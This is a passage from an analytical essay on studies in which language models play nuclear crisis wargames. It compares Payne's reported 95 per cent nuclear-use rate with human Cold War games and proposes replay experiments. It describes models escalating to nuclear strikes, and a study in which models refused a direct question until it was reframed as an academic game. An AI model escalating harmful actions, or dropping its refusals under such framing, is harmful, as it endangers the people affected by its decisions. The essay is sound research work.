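In the Cold War games, the human umpires, called Control, could reject an implausible order, have a neutral country offer to mediate, or ask a team whether it really meant to attack. The program that replaced Control in Payne's study could do none of these things.

Control could also push towards escalation, as it did when it moved the clock forward thirty days in POLEX II, so removing Control does not necessarily raise the rate of nuclear use. Payne's accident rule, however, clearly pushes towards escalation, since the program never replaced an action with a milder one.

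Giving Control's job to another language model could introduce a new problem. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that in an open-ended game run by models, the model's language determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulation. He calls one of the resulting failures "escalation-through-adjudication". Payne avoided this by using fixed rules, but they let the simulated world respond in only a few ways.

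Each model also decided alone, whereas Cold War players had teammates who could object to a plan. The model did have to reflect and forecast before acting, which encouraged some deliberation. Committees don't always moderate their members, so the lack of teammates could matter little. Researchers could easily test this by having several models debate each move.

### Readiness or scenario

One reading of the results is that these models are unusually ready to use nuclear weapons. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) leans towards this view. He notes that the models discussed nuclear strikes as instruments of policy and treated all-out war, not first use, as the line to avoid. He adds that they expressed little horror, even though they had been reminded of the devastating consequences. The open-ended games are good evidence for this reading, because eight of nine went nuclear without a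 deadline.

The models' tone is weaker evidence, because Pauly's players, like the models, rarely mentioned ethics, yet they held back from using nuclear weapons. People and models therefore seem to differ more in the conclusions they reach than in whether they discuss nuclear weapons in practical terms.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that any real readiness to escalate may come from the texts available for training, which lean heavily towards threats, resolve and deterrence and contain much less about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats believable, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on what they publish would learn more of the exaggeration than the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that these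 texts caused the behaviour in Payne's games.

They also call it a category error to treat games between models as evidence about human conflict. That is a fair warning against forecasting a war from Payne's results, but the human record can still serve as a standard for judging models.

The other reading is that Payne's scenarios and rules produced the result. The LessWrong critique emphasises that aggression helped players to win and that accidents only ever escalated the conflict. In the blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, skyresearch objects that Payne never varied the wording of his prompts to test whether it affected the results, and had no human players in the same scenarios. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline supports these critics, because it shows that circumstances could move a model most of the way from human levels of restraint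 to certain nuclear use.

The most serious of these objections is that no humans played the games. Payne writes that the rates are remarkably high by historical standards, but no historical leader has faced the options and rules in his games. Experienced officials might also have used nuclear weapons in most of them, in which case the 95 per cent rate would reflect the design of the game rather than the models.

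The scenarios cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently in the same open-ended games, and neither can a fixed readiness to escalate, because GPT-5.2 did not show one until it faced a deadline. Most likely, the design made all three models more likely to escalate, and Claude and Gemini needed less pressure to do so. How much of the gap each factor explains is unknown.

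Later studies have changed the design more often than they have repeated it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models compete over a fictional resource and varied only the language of the prompt. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. How a question is framed can therefore determine whether a model will consider nuclear use at all. The game's rules are also very different from those of a Cold War wargame, because only one side has nuclear weapons and it wins by launching them.

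League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. In September 2026, their answer to the title's question was "We don't know." Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models quickly and to behave differently, so his rates should always be quoted with the models' names, not as rates for language models in general.

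### Experts and models in the same game

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same scenario. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in their 2024 study *Human vs. Machine*, which used a crisis between the United States and China and had 214 national security experts as its human players. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the experiment with 115 teams, co-wrote the study.

According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to represent meaningful differences in character. Their greater aggression is the best available evidence that models escalate more readily than people, because both were given the same scenario. Their sensitivity to framing also supports the critics, because it suggests that a different briefing could have changed the gap between models and experts.

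A model could be more aggressive overall than the experts, by ordering more conventional strikes, and still never use nuclear weapons first. The study is also from 2024, so all its models are at least one generation older than GPT-5.2. It is a better guide to how to run the comparison than to how current models would behave.

An earlier test by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, also published in 2024, is mainly of historical interest. They ran five models through three scenarios, each with eight simulated countries. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the models included Meta's Llama-2 Chat and earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and they escalated readily and sometimes used nuclear weapons. The results show that models escalate outside Payne's program too. However, the test had no human players for comparison, and its results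 reveal little about models released two years later.

### Replaying the Cold War games

There are two kinds of player and two kinds of game, and results exist for only half of the combinations.

| Players | Cold War format: teams, free-text moves, human Control | Payne's format: one decider, a menu, a program |
|---|---|---|
| People | First use in 2 of 26 games | Missing |
| Language models | Missing | Reported use in 20 of 21 games |

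Having people play Payne's game would be the quicker experiment, because he has published the code. Security professionals would receive the same briefings, deadlines and menu of actions, with accidents switched off or recorded separately. If they also fired nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the game's design would be enough to explain the models' behavior.

A more informative experiment would have models play the scenarios in the declassified files. The researchers should choose the games before looking at how they ended, using the same inclusion criteria as the base rate. Ideally they would use all 26 of Pauly's games, including the two in which players used nuclear weapons. Some files will probably be too incomplete to use, and the human rate would then have to be recalculated for the remaining games.

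Models may have read about the original wargames, since the SIGMA reports are online, and a model that recognises one might repeat what the players did. Researchers should change the names of countries, leaders and places, and move the dates, but keep the balance of forces, the distances, the alliances and the time available for a decision. They could then ask the model in a new session which historical crisis the scenario resembles, and report results for recognised scenarios separately. Playing some games with the original names would show how much the changes affect the results.

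Cold War players knew they were risking Berlin or fighting over Vietnam, and the invented countries in the disguised games may not arouse the same concern for reputation or civilian lives. Some teams of present-day experts should play the disguised games too, which would also show whether professionals have changed since the 1960s.

As soon as a model departs from what the original team did, Control's next update no longer fits. One way around this is to test a single decision at a time. The model receives the file up to a certain move, writes its own orders for that move, and then starts the next one from the historical situation. If it fires in a share h of the runs at each decision, the chance that it would have fired at some point in a game of m team-moves is

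$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-h_j)$$

The average of this figure over all the games can be compared directly with 7.7 per cent.

This needs many runs, because small risks add up. A 2 per cent chance of firing at each of 12 decisions gives a 22 per cent chance of firing at least once in the game, yet 50 runs of one such decision would show no firing more than a third of the time. Several hundred runs per decision would be safer. Preparing the files would be the main expense, but computing costs shouldn't prevent this, since skyresearch estimates that access to the models for Payne's entire tournament cost less than $30.

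In a partly similar study, the Heritage Foundation (2026) did 100 runs of GPT-5.1 on a scenario from a tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon, varying assumptions such as alliance cohesion and appetite for risk. This shows that repeated runs are practical, but the prompt included data from the exercise itself, which a replay would have to withhold from the model.

A model tested on one move at a time may continue the cautious style of the rounds it has just read, so the researchers should also run complete games. Human umpires would write new updates without knowing whether a team consists of people or models, and teams would write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Half of the model teams could consist of a single model, and the other half could be groups with separate roles, including a military adviser. Lamparth's results suggest that such a group might lack a human team's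 differences of character, so its agreement should not be taken as evidence of careful debate.

Coders should then apply the rules used for the Cold War files without knowing who played. They should record a model's refusal to take part separately, because refusing to play doesn't show restraint in the crisis.

The researchers should decide in advance which results would count as unusual. The thresholds below assume one complete game for each of Pauly's 26 scenarios, plus 21 human games in Payne's format. If people and models had the same rate, a gap as large as the one at each threshold would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

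| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Models fire in 9 or more of 26 Cold War games | Unusually ready to use nuclear weapons, even under human conditions |
| Models fire in 3 to 8 of 26 | Inconclusive, because the human record is too small |
| Models fire in 0 to 2 of 26 | No sign of unusual readiness; Payne's design becomes the likelier cause |
| People fire in 15 or more of 21 games in Payne's format | No clear difference from the models; the design is enough to produce very high rates |
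| People fire in 14 or fewer of 21 | Models are readier than people in the same game |
| Single models fire often, but groups of models do not | Deciding alone explains much of the gap |

A model could also match the human rate of nuclear use and still behave unusually. It might strike an adversary without nuclear weapons, which Pauly's players never did, or strike on the first move, before its conventional options had failed. In either case, its reasons for escalating would differ from the human players' reasons. Researchers should therefore publish the target, timing and stated reason for every nuclear strike, along with the total.
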